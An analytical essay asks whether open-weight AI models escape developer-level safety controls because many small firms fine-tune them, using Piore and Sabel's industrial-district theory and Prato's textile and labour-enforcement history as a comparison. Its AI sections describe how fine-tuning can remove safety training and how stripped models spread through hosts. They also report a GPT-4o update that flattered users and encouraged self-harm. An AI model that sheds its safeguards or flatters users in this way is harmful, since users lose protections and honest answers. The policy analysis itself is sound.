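# Flexible specialization and the fine-tuning of open-weight AI models: do many small specialist firms defeat controls on the original developer?

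## The comparison and the three claims it makes

Flexible specialization is a way of organising production in which skilled workers use general-purpose equipment to make varied goods that change often. Michael Piore and Charles Sabel, two American social scientists, set out the idea in *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984) as a rival to mass production, in which special-purpose machines make standard goods in long runs. Their hopes rested on industrial districts, places where many small firms in one trade divide the work among themselves and share skills, suppliers and institutions. One example was the wool town of Prato in Tuscany.

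A few large developers publish AI models that anyone can download, and many firms, groups and hobbyists alter them and pass on the results. This arrangement looks a little like an industrial district. The likeness matters for AI policy because many safeguards depend on the original developer, who may have little control over a large number of small specialists.

### Open weights and the people who adapt them

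A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They shape how the model responds, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most such models are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data and training code.

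A base model is the model that others start from. Training one usually costs so much that only a large developer can do it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, and a hobbyist might use one illustrator's drawings. LoRA, a popular low-cost method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them.

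A derivative is any model made from another model's weights. People can make one by fine-tuning, by merging (combining the weights of two or more models), or by compression (storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine). Redistributors convert other people's models into forms that are easier to run and republish them, with little or no training of their own. A host is a platform from which people download models, such as Hugging Face or, for image generation, Civitai.

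Fine-tuning does not require open weights, since several developers sell it as a service for models they keep closed. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) explains that with these services, customers supply data and the provider updates the model, so customers never access the parameters directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the business arrangement, in which the provider supplies the model and computing and the customer supplies data and knowledge of the field.

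The provider therefore has several chances to refuse. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, and the company then tests the result in 13 categories of harm, including threats, self-harm and instructions for crime. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. Microsoft also screens the training data and rejects the job if they contain harmful material above a set severity. A provider can also refuse later. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how, for its newer hosted models, the company can return an error, block a single user or end a whole organisation's access.

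The provider can even stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and to inactive customers on 2 July, and will accept no new jobs from anyone from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will remain available only until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model runs much the same training on their own machine or a rented one, and nobody checks the data or the result. They end up with a file they can keep, sell or upload to a host under a new name, and the developer may never hear of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers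 found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards through a hosted service, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. (The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.) The difference is that the host of a closed model can still respond afterwards.

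### What the developer controls, and when

A developer-level control is a safeguard or legal duty that rests only on the original developer. There are five main kinds, listed here in the order they usually apply.

- Data filtering acts before the main training run. The developer takes out, say, material on biological weapons, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate a capability that was never there. A user can still hand the model a textbook, though, and results vary: Casper and colleagues cite filtering that sharply cut models' knowledge of biological risks, and a filter on gpt-oss that did not work.

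- Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, comes after the main run. It travels inside the weights, so every unaltered copy has it. Later training can weaken or remove it, sometimes by accident, when a user fine-tunes on quite harmless data. Developers have tried to make safeguards that resist this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, described the technical methods for open-weight models as immature.

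- Tests and reports fall between training and release. For an open-weight model the telling test is what it can do once someone has tampered with it, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test beforehand. Some reporting is a legal duty that depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, give the thresholds as 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier AI.

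- The decision to release is the developer's last moment of full control. It need not be a plain yes or no. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026: vetted security partners tried it first, wider access through Z.AI's own service followed, and the weights came last. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one.

- Licence terms attach at download and govern what people do afterwards, at least on paper. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Some 61.4% carried permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and only 21.2% cited a policy on acceptable use. Developers often have no practical way to spot a breach, let alone remedy it. The makers of the Apertus models, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), put their download behind a gate that records each user's assent to such a policy. Someone who gets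 a copy from a friend passes through no gate.

Four of the five operate before anyone outside the developer has the weights. Licence terms are the exception, and they work only if the developer can find the offender and is willing to go to court.

### The three claims

The comparison with industrial districts is usually presented as a single argument that controls on the big developer cannot work because many small specialists adapt these models. That argument contains three claims.

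1. The open-weight economy resembles an industrial district.

2. Controls on the original developer alone fail.

3. They fail because of that resemblance.

A reader could accept either of the first two without the other, and could accept both and still reject the causal link between them.

A control "fails" when people who want the behaviour it should prevent can get it without much trouble, so failure is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic goal is therefore to make undoing them onerous. By that standard, a safeguard that takes a determined expert a month to undo is a partial success, and one that takes an afternoon is close to worthless. Because the claim is about controls on the developer "alone", a safeguard that holds only because hosts also take down altered copies is evidence for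 the claim.

No published study appears to have applied Piore and Sabel's theory to open-weight AI, so the comparison is an analogy and not an established finding.

The closest economic analysis, Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), suggests that open AI is less like a district than a global value chain, in which many firms carry out production but a few lead firms steer it. Foster argues that large developers give models away to win users, set technical standards and draw customers to their other services. He calls releases such as DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen "controlled openness". Firms that adapt these models have wide freedom to host, alter and sell them, but they remain dependent because they lack the data and computing to build a rival.

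That pattern has a precedent. Phenomenal World's essay *Brave New World* (2024) argues that big companies broke up into networks of smaller ones, much as Piore and Sabel had forecast. But the lead firms kept the patents, brands and copyrights, and with them most of the profit, while nominally independent subcontractors competed to serve them. The essay has almost nothing on AI, but it is a useful warning against counting small firms and concluding that they form a district.

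Foster presents a conceptual sketch and asks for case studies to fill it in, so the paper offers a rival description more than a refutation. Dependence of this kind would also do little to make developer-level controls effective, because even if a small firm badly needs Alibaba's next model, it can alter the last one without Alibaba's help.

### Copying or a district?

The causal claim needs its own test because controls on the original developer could fail for a much simpler reason. Weights are a file that people can copy without limit, and nobody can recall the copies. One capable person could strip out a safeguard and upload the result, and everyone else would only have to download it.

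Tse and colleagues describe something close to this. They sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. They worry most about how the tiers interact. A professional team strips the safeguards and republishes the model, and ordinary users then run it unchanged. This takes only one team and doesn't require a division of labour or shared institutions.

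That is failure through copying. Failure through a district would mean that no one person could defeat the safeguard alone, but many specialists could by each doing part of the work. The two call for different remedies. If copying is the cause, the number of small firms hardly matters, and effort should go into measures taken before release or at the hosts. If a district is the cause, the suppliers, tools and meeting places its firms share become worth a regulator's attention.

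A district could also worsen a failure it did not cause. Its members might produce altered models in languages, sizes and specialities that the first tamperer would never have bothered with. They could cut costs by reusing one another's tools and data, and redistributors could make an altered model easy to use by shrinking it to run on a laptop. The district's persistence may matter most. When a host deletes an account, or a developer releases a new base model with better safeguards, a district has other people who know what to do next, whereas a lone expert may have lost interest.

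One way to tell these explanations apart is to imagine that only one or two of the actors remained. If the altered models would still reach most of the people who want them, copying explains the failure. If the supply would stop, or remain limited to last year's models, the district helps explain it.

The answer may change as models grow. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, and they expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse them. Fewer people can then be the first to modify a model, although it still takes only one. Data filtering also makes tampering harder, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. A tamperer has to find the missing material and train the model on it, and that is probably where specialisation matters, if it matters anywhere.

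The causal claim might even be backwards. Flexible specialization, as Piore and Sabel describe it, depends on a community that limits harmful kinds of competition. A true district might restrain its members, through trade bodies or reputation, in ways that scattered anonymous accounts cannot. Controls on the original developer could then be failing partly because the open-weight economy is not enough like a district.

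### Questions for each AI case

The same five questions apply to every AI case.

- How many actors are there, and how much of the work do the largest few do? Thousands of accounts can hide the fact that a handful of them supply nearly everyone.

- Who holds the scarce input? It might be the base model, computing, data or skill. If a single developer holds it, Foster's value chain is the better description.

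- What binds the actors together? Contracts, licences, common tools and a shared host are all ties of some sort, but people who merely use the same website are not yet a community.

- Where did the control act: on the developer, the firm that fine-tuned the model, the redistributor or the host?

- What happened next? A safeguard that somebody defeated is evidence that developer-level controls fail. It counts towards the district explanation only if the defeat, or its spread, took many hands.

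## Prato and Piore and Sabel's account of flexible specialization

In *The Second Industrial Divide*, Piore and Sabel argued that mass production had won through politics and historical circumstance, not technological necessity, and that the crisis of the 1970s had reopened the question of how to organize production. They were opposing the usual view of the 1960s and 1970s. Most economists then regarded small workshops as leftovers and thought every industrial country was heading towards the large American factory, differing only in how far it had got.

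### How mass production won

Piore and Sabel dated the first industrial divide to the nineteenth century, when the techniques of mass production appeared. As Berger recounts in *Toward a Third Industrial Divide?* (2012), countries adopted those techniques with different results. Italy and Germany kept many of their craft trades alongside the new factories, while in the United States some mixture of competition and repression wiped out most of the skilled craft firms. This difference suggests that technology alone did not determine the outcome.

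*Strategies of economic adaptation* (2010) describes how Sabel and the historian Jonathan Zeitlin argued in 1985 that other institutions could have supported modern growth, and in 1997 documented alternatives that had persisted in a variety of industries well into the twentieth century. The survival of these alternatives is good evidence that mass production was not the only workable system, but weaker evidence that craft production could have replaced it, since a trade can last for decades in a niche that large manufacturers never wanted.

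Mass production also had a weakness that mattered little while demand kept growing. A machine that makes only one part pays for itself only if it runs near full capacity, so the factory needs steady supplies, labor and demand. The 1970s brought strikes, unstable oil prices and rising inflation, as Phenomenal World points out. Consumers in rich countries already owned the standard goods, and factories in developing countries had begun to make the same ones. Piore and Sabel thought a rigid system would have coped badly with almost any of these problems, though they did not claim to know which had caused the crisis.

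Piore and Sabel saw two possible solutions. Governments could act together to keep world demand high, so that mass producers had buyers again, or industry could turn to flexible specialization, starting from the surviving craft trades. Near the end of the book they imagined combining the two, with standard goods moving to poorer countries while the rich ones kept high technology and revived their craft districts in machine tools, clothing, shoes and textiles.

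### The three elements of the definition

The book describes flexible specialization as "a strategy of permanent innovation", in a passage that New Learning Online's *After Fordism* reprints. A firm that follows this strategy tries to keep up with change rather than control it. The strategy's three elements are multi-use equipment, skilled workers, and an industrial community, created through politics, that "restricts the forms of competition to those favoring innovation".

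Multi-use equipment lets a firm move from one product to another. In *Italian Small Business Development*, a working paper based on their visits to small Italian firms, Piore and Sabel (1981) describe a shop that had bought an injection-moulding machine to make plastic chairs. When the market for chairs collapsed, the owners devised a product they could make on the same machine, a nozzle for a new kind of irrigation system.

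These small firms needed skilled workers because they won customers by proposing new designs. A firm had to know quickly whether it could make a design at a price the customer would pay, and the people who ran the machines were best placed to answer. Owners, engineers and machinists therefore worked closely together and treated rank as a formality, though they often left out unskilled workers.

The other two elements depend on the political one. Any firm can win an order by having a better idea or by paying its workers less, and paying less is quicker. Once one firm cuts wages, its competitors have to follow, and soon nobody has the money or patience to develop new designs. Piore and Sabel thought a district needs some way to stop firms from competing like this. Without one, a district with multi-use equipment and skilled workers could just as well be made up of sweatshops.

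Italian economists explain the flexibility slightly differently. Dei Ottati (2016), in *Marshallian Industrial District*, argues that it comes more from the organisation than from the technology. When demand changes, the firms that hold the orders regroup the specialists they need, and the specialists find other customers. On that reading, the district can be flexible even if each firm's machinery is quite specialised.

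### Marshall and the Italian researchers

Many of these ideas predate 1984. In the nineteenth century, the English economist Alfred Marshall studied the metalworkers of Sheffield and the textile towns of Lancashire. He concluded that many small workshops gathered in one district could generally gain the advantages of large-scale production as well as a few large factories could. He called these advantages external economies, because a firm gets them from its neighbours rather than from its own size. A spinner in a spinning town, for example, can hire trained workers without training them. Marshall also wrote of an "industrial atmosphere", in which people pick up a trade's know-how by living among those who practise it.

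Giacomo Becattini, an economist in Florence, revived Marshall's idea to explain why small firms were multiplying in Tuscany. He first used the term "industrial district" for the region in 1978, and a year later proposed that economists study districts as well as sectors. He defined a district as a place where a community of people and a population of firms tend to merge. In 1979 the municipality of Prato commissioned him to study the town's post-war development, and he and a team that included Dei Ottati spent 18 years on the study.

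In *Tre Italie* (1977), the sociologist Arnaldo Bagnasco described a "Third Italy" of small firms in the centre and north-east, distinct from the industrial triangle of Milan, Turin and Genoa and from the poorer South. He traced its growth to local society as much as to markets. Sebastiano Brusco, an economist in Modena, studied the small firms of neighbouring Emilia-Romagna and later named the unwritten rules by which people in a district cooperate while they compete "behavioural codes".

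Piore and Sabel built these local findings into a general theory of how industry might develop. *Giacomo Becattini Presentation* credits their book with doing more than any other work to make the Italian districts known internationally.

### One order of cloth in Prato

Prato has a long history in textiles, but its system of tiny firms is fairly recent. Until the Second World War, according to Trivellin (2020), the town had two ways of making cloth. Large mills carried out the whole process and exported standard goods such as plaids and army blankets, while teams of firms that each did one phase worked for the clothing trade. The large mills dominated from the 1910s to the 1960s and then broke up. Wartime destruction, which by some estimates took a third of the looms and 80% of the spinning mills, helped to start the breakup. The small firms also benefited from changing fashion, because customers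 who had once bought plain blankets by the thousand now wanted coat cloth that changed every season.

The central figure in the new system was the *impannatore*, a merchant-designer with little or no plant. Suppose that a German coat maker sees a sample of soft checked wool and asks for 3,000 metres of it in darker colours. The impannatore works out whether the district can make it at a price the coat maker will accept, takes the order and buys the raw material. From then on the impannatore owns the material and pays other firms to work on it. In Prato the raw material has often been old clothes, and Comune di Prato's *Sustainability and Innovation* describes the steps:

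1. *Cenciaioli*, or rag workers, sort the old textiles by hand according to colour and fibre.

2. Other workers wash and dry the rags, tear them back into loose fibre, and treat the fibre to remove whatever is not textile.

3. A spinning firm cards the fibre, which means combing it into a loose web, and spins it into yarn.

4. A weaving firm, perhaps a family with a few looms, makes the cloth.

5. A dye house colours it, and a finishing firm gives it the feel and surface that the customer saw in the sample.

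The impannatore then checks the cloth and ships it. If the coat maker wants something lighter and smoother next year, the impannatore can leave out the rag workers, buy new wool and go to a different spinner, without re-equipping a mill or laying off a spinning department.

Economists call the impannatore's business a final firm and the specialists phase firms. Each phase firm usually worked for more than one final firm. A final firm might build steady relations with a handful of specialists, forming what Dei Ottati calls a team of firms, but these teams stayed open, and a weaver who disliked one impannatore's rates could look for another. In *The Second Industrial Divide*, the impannatore brokers work and also urges the specialists to experiment with new materials and processes, and their successes give him something new to sell.

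The district is still large. Comune di Prato's *Prato Textile District* gives a recent count of 7,119 active firms, with nearly 43,000 employees (about six per firm) and €2.3 billion a year in exports. The firms weave around 100 million square metres of fabric a year. But only 2,548 of them are in textiles, while the other 4,571 make clothing. The older wool trade has shrunk. Italy's 2001 census recorded 789 fewer spinning establishments and 1,669 fewer weaving establishments in the district than the 1991 census.

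### What held the firms together

A system like this offers many chances to cheat. An impannatore can make promises to a weaver and then refuse to pay, a dyer can show one customer's colours to another, and a spinner who has just bought an expensive machine may get no work.

Piore and Sabel were most interested in the spinner's risk. A small firm will buy unusual equipment only if its owner expects friends to pass on orders for it, even when they gain nothing by it at the time. The whole trade can modernise only where people trust one another that much, because otherwise nobody dares to go first. Piore and Sabel attributed this trust to specialisation rather than to Italian good nature. They found that small subcontractors doing the same work competed ruthlessly, but that cooperation grew as firms specialised, because a firm that has concentrated on one thing needs its neighbours as soon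 as a customer asks for anything else. Firms did each other favours because any of them might be the next to need one.

Much of the enforcement came through reputation, because in a town where everyone in the trade knew everyone else, a cheat lost more than one customer. Piore (2008), in *Conceptualizing the Dynamics of Industrial Districts*, adds that people also worked for one another's admiration. He compares them to professional athletes, who compete for fame but need the other players both to have a game and to recognise a good move. This may explain why innovation in districts usually came as many small variations on existing products, which a neighbour in the same trade could appreciate.

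Firms also shared what they could not afford separately. Three workshops with three lathes each did as well as one workshop with nine, but a firm of ten people can seldom employ an accountant or a marketing department. Artisans' associations provided those services, and consortia bought raw materials and arranged bank loans on better terms than a single firm could get. Bologna built industrial parks near the city, some with more than 300 shops of 10 to 15 people each. Local savings banks and cooperative banks lent to small businesses, and some local institutions provided training, quality control and child care.

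None of this stops a firm from cutting wages. Piore and Sabel gave unions a role in preventing that, which surprised many readers. Employers in a trade with many small firms and easy entry benefit from a wage floor, because a price war ruins them all, but each also gains by paying less than the others. They will therefore accept a union strong enough to hold the whole trade to the same terms, but a weak one is no use to them. Italian law made this harder, since the statute on union rights in the workplace did not apply to firms with 15 workers or fewer. Even so, many small employers in central Italy joined associations that bargained with the unions, and kept to many union standards in shops where the union had no official presence. Loyalty helped, since some owners had been skilled workers and union members themselves, and in Emilia-Romagna most workers seemed to have an entrepreneur somewhere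 in the family.

Subcontracting rates needed a minimum as much as wages did. A family that weaves on its own looms has no employer, so an impannatore who forces down the rate for weaving is in effect cutting the family's pay. Dei Ottati describes periodic agreements between trade associations that covered subcontracts as well as employment. By ruling out the easiest ways to cut costs, these agreements pushed firms to compete on design and quality.

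Local government was the remaining support. *Il Caso Italiano and Globalization* (2023) looks back on a well-known research effort of 1974 whose participants had concluded that Italian politics was stuck. That was true in Rome, where they had been looking, but they had missed the towns and regions, where politics was turning small industry into districts. The Communist Party, which ran many of these towns, helped because it believed that fascism had triumphed when workers stood apart from peasants and small proprietors, and it did not want to lose the small proprietors again. The party protected the artisans, while the unions tried to curb abuses in the artisans' shops. The two acted together only in extreme cases, such as closing very dangerous plants.

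The importance of these institutions in Prato itself is debatable. Accounts of the town's success usually stress how freely its firms could use labour. Trigilia, in *Estrategias de flexibilidad*, accepts that this freedom was important but thinks it has led people to underrate the unions, the employers' associations and the municipality. The two explanations are compatible, because light rules may have helped small firms to start and the institutions may then have kept them from competing in the worst ways.

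### The objections

The American economist Bennett Harrison thought that admirers of the districts had misjudged who was in charge. In *Lean and Mean* (1994), he argued that big companies had moved production to suppliers without giving up control, much as Phenomenal World would argue thirty years later. He called this "concentration without centralization", and he saw lead firms and business groups gaining control inside the Italian districts too.

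The impannatore and the weaver were never quite equals, even in Prato's best years, because the impannatore had the design and the customer and the weaver had only the looms. The impannatore couldn't dictate terms because there were many others, and because small firms could reach foreign buyers through a large body of agents and intermediaries. Dei Ottati describes how this access weakened in the 1990s, when large retail chains spread and began to import cheap goods directly. A good design is worth less to the small firm that created it when the firm can reach shops only through a few big buyers.

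Ash Amin and Kevin Robins also objected, in *The Re-emergence of Regional Economies?* (1990), that the theory generalised from a few favoured regions and that areas of small firms had much less in common than it suggested. Some relied on skill and design, others on low pay, family labour and the evasion of taxes and labour law.

Piore and Sabel had conceded much of this in 1981. They wrote that large firms had begun to subcontract in the early 1970s mainly to escape the unions, that wages in the small shops were at first below union scale, and that some were simply sweatshops. They claimed that the better firms had outgrown these origins by developing their own products. The wage figures for Emilia-Romagna support them. In 1969 wages there were 90% of the national average and almost 20% below those of Piedmont, the richest industrial region. By 1977 they were just above the national average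 and less than 4% below Piedmont's. Over roughly the same years, the province of Modena rose from 17th to third in Italy in income per head.

These figures make it unlikely that the region relied mainly on cheap labour. But they are averages for one successful region, so they are weak evidence against the criticism that the theory generalised too far. Piore and Sabel acknowledged that most of the workshops they visited were of the modern type. They also thought conclusive proof was hard to find, either for their own reading or for the rival one, in which small firms merely filled gaps left by mass producers.

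Paul Hirst and Jonathan Zeitlin replied to the critics in *Flexible Specialization versus Post-Fordism* (1991). They argued that mass production and flexible specialization are ideal types, simplified models against which to compare real industries. Most firms combine the two, and a large company can specialize flexibly if it gives its units enough freedom. The theory therefore did not predict that small firms would take over. Whether a district prospers depends on the institutions that people build and maintain there.

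This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the survival of big companies refutes the theory. It also deals with the sweatshops, since a district without the right institutions is not an example of flexible specialization. But if nearly every industry is a hybrid, and every failure is taken to show that the institutions were missing, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The remaining testable claim is that local institutions can keep firms competing through innovation when times are hard, as they soon became.

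### What happened to the districts

The districts held up well at first. Between 1991 and 2001, according to Dei Ottati, their manufacturing employment fell by only 0.8%, compared with 6.1% in Italy as a whole and 13.1% in areas of large firms. The next decade was much worse. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports undercut Italian clothing, textiles and shoes, and the financial crisis followed. By 2011 the districts had lost about 45,000 manufacturing establishments and 21% of their manufacturing jobs, slightly more than the 19% lost nationally.

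The averages hide large differences between districts, even in the same trade. Italy's statistical office identified 51 districts where total employment grew over that decade, and 22 of these had changed their specialisation, mostly to light engineering. It also found 19 with particularly heavy losses. Many surviving firms had moved upmarket. Italian shoe production fell by about half between 2000 and 2010, but its value fell by only 20%. This variety is consistent with Hirst and Zeitlin's expectation that local choices would matter, but doesn't prove it, because job counts cannot show whether the successful districts had better institutions or just happened to make things that China did not yet sell.

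Harrison's objection has gained strength since 1994, at least in fashion. In over half of the districts in one statistical study, medium-sized firms grew stronger between 2001 and 2011. Most of the shoes from the Riviera del Brenta, near Venice, now go to houses such as Dior and Prada, and the luxury group LVMH has bought a firm there outright. Berger finds that something like flexible specialization did spread outside the districts, but through global supply chains that digital technology made possible. Each company in these chains keeps a few core functions and buys in the rest, an arrangement very different from a town of artisans who know one another.

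Lead firms can also depend on a district, however. After an earthquake in 2012 damaged Mirandola, a town near Modena that makes medical devices, the foreign multinationals there rebuilt their plants in the town because they could not find the same mix of skills elsewhere. A lead firm that needs a particular district has less power over it than one that can place its orders anywhere.

The later record on cheap labour is worse for the theory. Phenomenal World notes that even Emilia-Romagna came to rely on low-paid immigrant workers to stay competitive. Berger reports that the number of Italian-owned textile and clothing firms in Prato fell by half after 2001, dropping below the number of Chinese-owned ones. Chinese immigrants owned most of the new firms, and many workshops ran under sweatshop conditions, with none of the earlier cooperation between employers and workers. Prato had kept its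 small firms and dense network of subcontractors, but a large part of its economy had lost the limits on wage-cutting.

Piore conceded in 2008 that districts "remain something of a mystery", that nobody could say with confidence why they arise in some places and not others or how long they will last, and that governments had found them very hard to reproduce. This is awkward for a theory in which politics creates the community. The most defensible version of the theory is narrower than the 1984 version. Districts like those Piore and Sabel described did exist, and for some decades after the war the best of them combined high wages with steady innovation. But they did so in a growing economy, with many independent routes to market and little competition from low-wage countries, and some of them lost their distinctive character when those conditions ended.

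### A checklist for districts

Small firms, versatile tools and skilled people are common, and an economy can have all of them without being a district. The harder features to find are the ones that turn a crowd of firms into a community and restrain the way its members compete. An economy counts as a district in Piore and Sabel's sense to the extent that it has the following:

1. Many independent firms do the work, and most of them can change customers or suppliers. A firm that lives on one buyer's orders is a dependent subcontractor, whatever its legal status.

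2. The firms divide production among themselves, as Prato's spinners, weavers and dyers do. If each firm does the whole job alone, there may be plenty of competition but there is no division of labour.

3. Firms can turn their equipment and skills to new uses, and they compete mainly by offering something different or better.

4. Know-how moves between firms, new firms keep starting, and fresh knowledge arrives from outside.

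5. Members deal with one another repeatedly, know whom they are dealing with, and can refuse to work with a cheat. In Italy a shared town made this possible. Becattini's definition requires such a place. Piore and Sabel's three elements do not mention one, so an online community might qualify if its members were identifiable and had a reputation to lose.

6. Shared institutions provide what single firms cannot afford, such as training, credit, testing or joint purchasing, and the members have a say in running them. A company that sells a service to everyone on its own terms is a supplier, even if nobody could manage without it.

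7. Some body or agreement sets limits on harmful competition and can enforce them across the whole trade. In the Italian districts this meant a floor under wages and subcontracting rates. Elsewhere the harm might be different, but there must be something that members could profitably do and that the community actually stops them from doing.

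## Prato's workshops and the enforcement of labour law

After Prato's clothing trade lost its own limits on wage-cutting, the Italian state tried to impose limits on thousands of small firms that could close and reopen almost at will. It first targeted the workshops and later the brands that bought from them.

Chinese immigrants started settling in Prato around 1990, and many sewed for Italian clothing firms as subcontractors. Some then moved into *pronto moda*, cheap fashion that reaches the shops within weeks, and began placing their own orders with Chinese-run workshops. By 2013, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Migrant workers die in factory fire*, the town had a reported 4,000 Chinese-owned businesses, plus others that operated illegally.

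### Why closing a workshop achieved so little

AP's *Fire Exposes Illegal Chinese Factories Problem In Italy* reports that the authorities raided Chinese-run factories more than 1,900 times in six and a half years and closed 909 of them for safety and labour violations. But the owners rarely fixed anything, preferring to reopen under a new name.

This was easy because a sewing workshop's value lies in its machines, workers and customers, and a new company can take over all of them while the old one keeps the fines. Bernasconi (2026), in *L'istituto dell'amministrazione giudiziaria, «temibile» concorrente del decreto «231»*, quotes the investigators' account of one example, which reached the Milan court in 2025. A worker complained that his employer had stopped paying him and then beaten him when he asked for his wages. When the police visited, the workshop's registered director could tell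 them nothing about the staff or the machines. His father ran the business and had suggested in 2024 that the son become the director of a new company. Another company at the same address had no workers, and the investigators presumed that the father had emptied it and replaced it with the new one.

Even when an owner gave up, a rival could take the orders. Paolo Storari, the Milan prosecutor behind most of the later fashion cases, described this to a Senate committee in 2026, using the example of cooperatives that supply labour to logistics companies. *Logistica e lavoro* (Capuzzo, 2026) reports that prosecutors used to bankrupt a cooperative that had evaded tax, and perhaps get its director three months of house arrest. The next day, a replacement would be operating in the same way and might charge even less.

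### The fire and the inspection programme

On the morning of 1 December 2013, a fire at Teresa Moda, a small clothing factory in Prato, killed seven Chinese workers. They were sleeping in a cardboard dormitory above a warehouse. The building had barred windows, no emergency exits and no fire alarm.

The Tuscany region responded with an emergency plan for workplace safety. It recruited extra inspectors and set out to visit 7,700 firms in and around Prato, Florence, Empoli and Pistoia. Visits began in September 2014. Police, labour inspectors or other officials joined the region's inspectors at 82% of the firms, and cultural mediators did so at 77%. Berti's presentation *Piano straordinario per il lavoro sicuro nell'area vasta del centro Toscana* gives the results for the first 16 months, using the region's own data.

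| Area | Firms visited | Already closed | Share of the rest in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prato | 2,279 | 49 | 80% |
| Florence | 1,232 | 55 | 41.5% |
| Empoli | 735 | 271 | 67.7% |
| Pistoia | 169 | 71 | 41.8% |
| Total | 4,415 | 446 | 66.2% |

Inspectors in Prato checked about 140 firms a month, roughly six times the rate of the earlier raids. They most often found unsafe machinery, bad wiring and poor hygiene, and they also recorded 480 cases of illegal dormitories.

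The inspectors also began to rely more on correction orders than on closures. The earlier raids had closed nearly half the factories they reached, while the new programme produced 227 seizures or closures and 2,517 orders to correct faults. Under Italian safety law, an owner who corrects a fault by the deadline and pays a reduced fine escapes prosecution, so an owner who expects a second visit has a reason to rewire the building instead of changing the company's name. Owners made 84.4% of the 2,994 corrections that inspectors had demanded by the end of April 2015. This is the best evidence that the programme worked, because firms of this kind had previously tended to disappear instead of complying. It does not show how many of the firms still complied a few years later.

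In December 2021 Regione Toscana (2021) itself assessed seven years of the programme. It reported that fewer than 16% of firms had been in order at the start, compared with at least half in Prato and over 60% across the wider health district by 2021. More than eight in ten firms complied with orders, and they no longer disappeared as they once had. The region also reported that firms' turnover had grown faster than the business cycle could explain, and suggested this might mean they were declaring more of their work.

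The starting figure exaggerates the improvement. It matches the 15.9% of firms in order that Berti gives for September 2014 alone, and by October the share was already 40.5%. A fairer baseline for Prato is the 20% of firms in order over the whole of the first 16 months. A rise from a fifth to a half is still large, though the body that ran the programme reported it.

There is less evidence that fear of inspection led firms to improve before their first visit. Inspectors found illegal dormitories at 11.8% of the firms they visited in September 2014 and at 21.3% in December 2015, while the share with faulty wiring hardly changed. Most of these were presumably first visits, since the inspectors were still working through their list.

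National labour inspectors visited 53 manufacturing firms in the Prato area during six weeks of checks between February and July 2022 and found 52 of them in breach, according to Ispettorato Nazionale del Lavoro's *A.L.T. Caporalato! Prato* (2022). Of the 340 workers they checked, 139 were working off the books. The inspectors probably chose firms they already suspected, so 98% is not an estimate for the whole town. The result is compatible with the region's better figures, because the regional programme was mainly about safety, and a workshop could be safe and still pay its staff illegally. At the end of 2015 the programme still listed agreements on tax evasion and irregular employment among its future plans.

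### Judicial administration of the brands

In 2024 the Milan court began to place companies at the top of the supply chain under judicial administration, a measure from Italy's anti-mafia code. Under Article 34, a court can appoint an administrator to a company if there is enough evidence that its business regularly helps people who face criminal proceedings for certain offences, including the exploitation of workers. The company need not have committed a crime itself, since negligence is enough, and the court can issue the order before hearing the company's side. An order lasts up to a year. The court can extend it by six months at a time to a maximum of two years, or lift it early if the company has reformed.

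The first fashion case concerned Alviero Martini, a maker of bags and accessories. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Alviero Martini Spa in amministrazione giudiziaria per sfruttamento lavorativo* names the company, which the published decree does not. In that decree, dated 15 January 2024, the Tribunale di Milano found that the company outsourced all its production to suppliers whose contracts barred them from subcontracting without permission. The suppliers subcontracted anyway, and four Chinese-run workshops made the goods. The workshop charged €22 for one large handbag, and two intermediaries added €25 and €38 before the bill reached the brand. Alviero Martini had never inspected the places where its bags were made. One of its directors said it checked only that a supplier was on the chamber of commerce's register.

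The court left the ordinary running of the business to its managers and confined the measure to relations with suppliers. The administrators had to:

- review every supply contract, and help to end those that led to exploitative workshops;
- approve new supply contracts and terminations, consulting the court about any worth more than €10,000;
- strengthen the company's internal controls and its checks on suppliers, and report on how far it had cooperated.

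Similar orders followed against Armani Operations, Manufactures Dior and Valentino Bags Lab. In July 2025, the court placed Loro Piana, a luxury label in the LVMH group, under administration for a year (Arini, 2025, *Sfruttamento del lavoro nella filiera della moda nel Milanese*). The workshop whose owner had installed his son as director was making Loro Piana's cashmere jackets.

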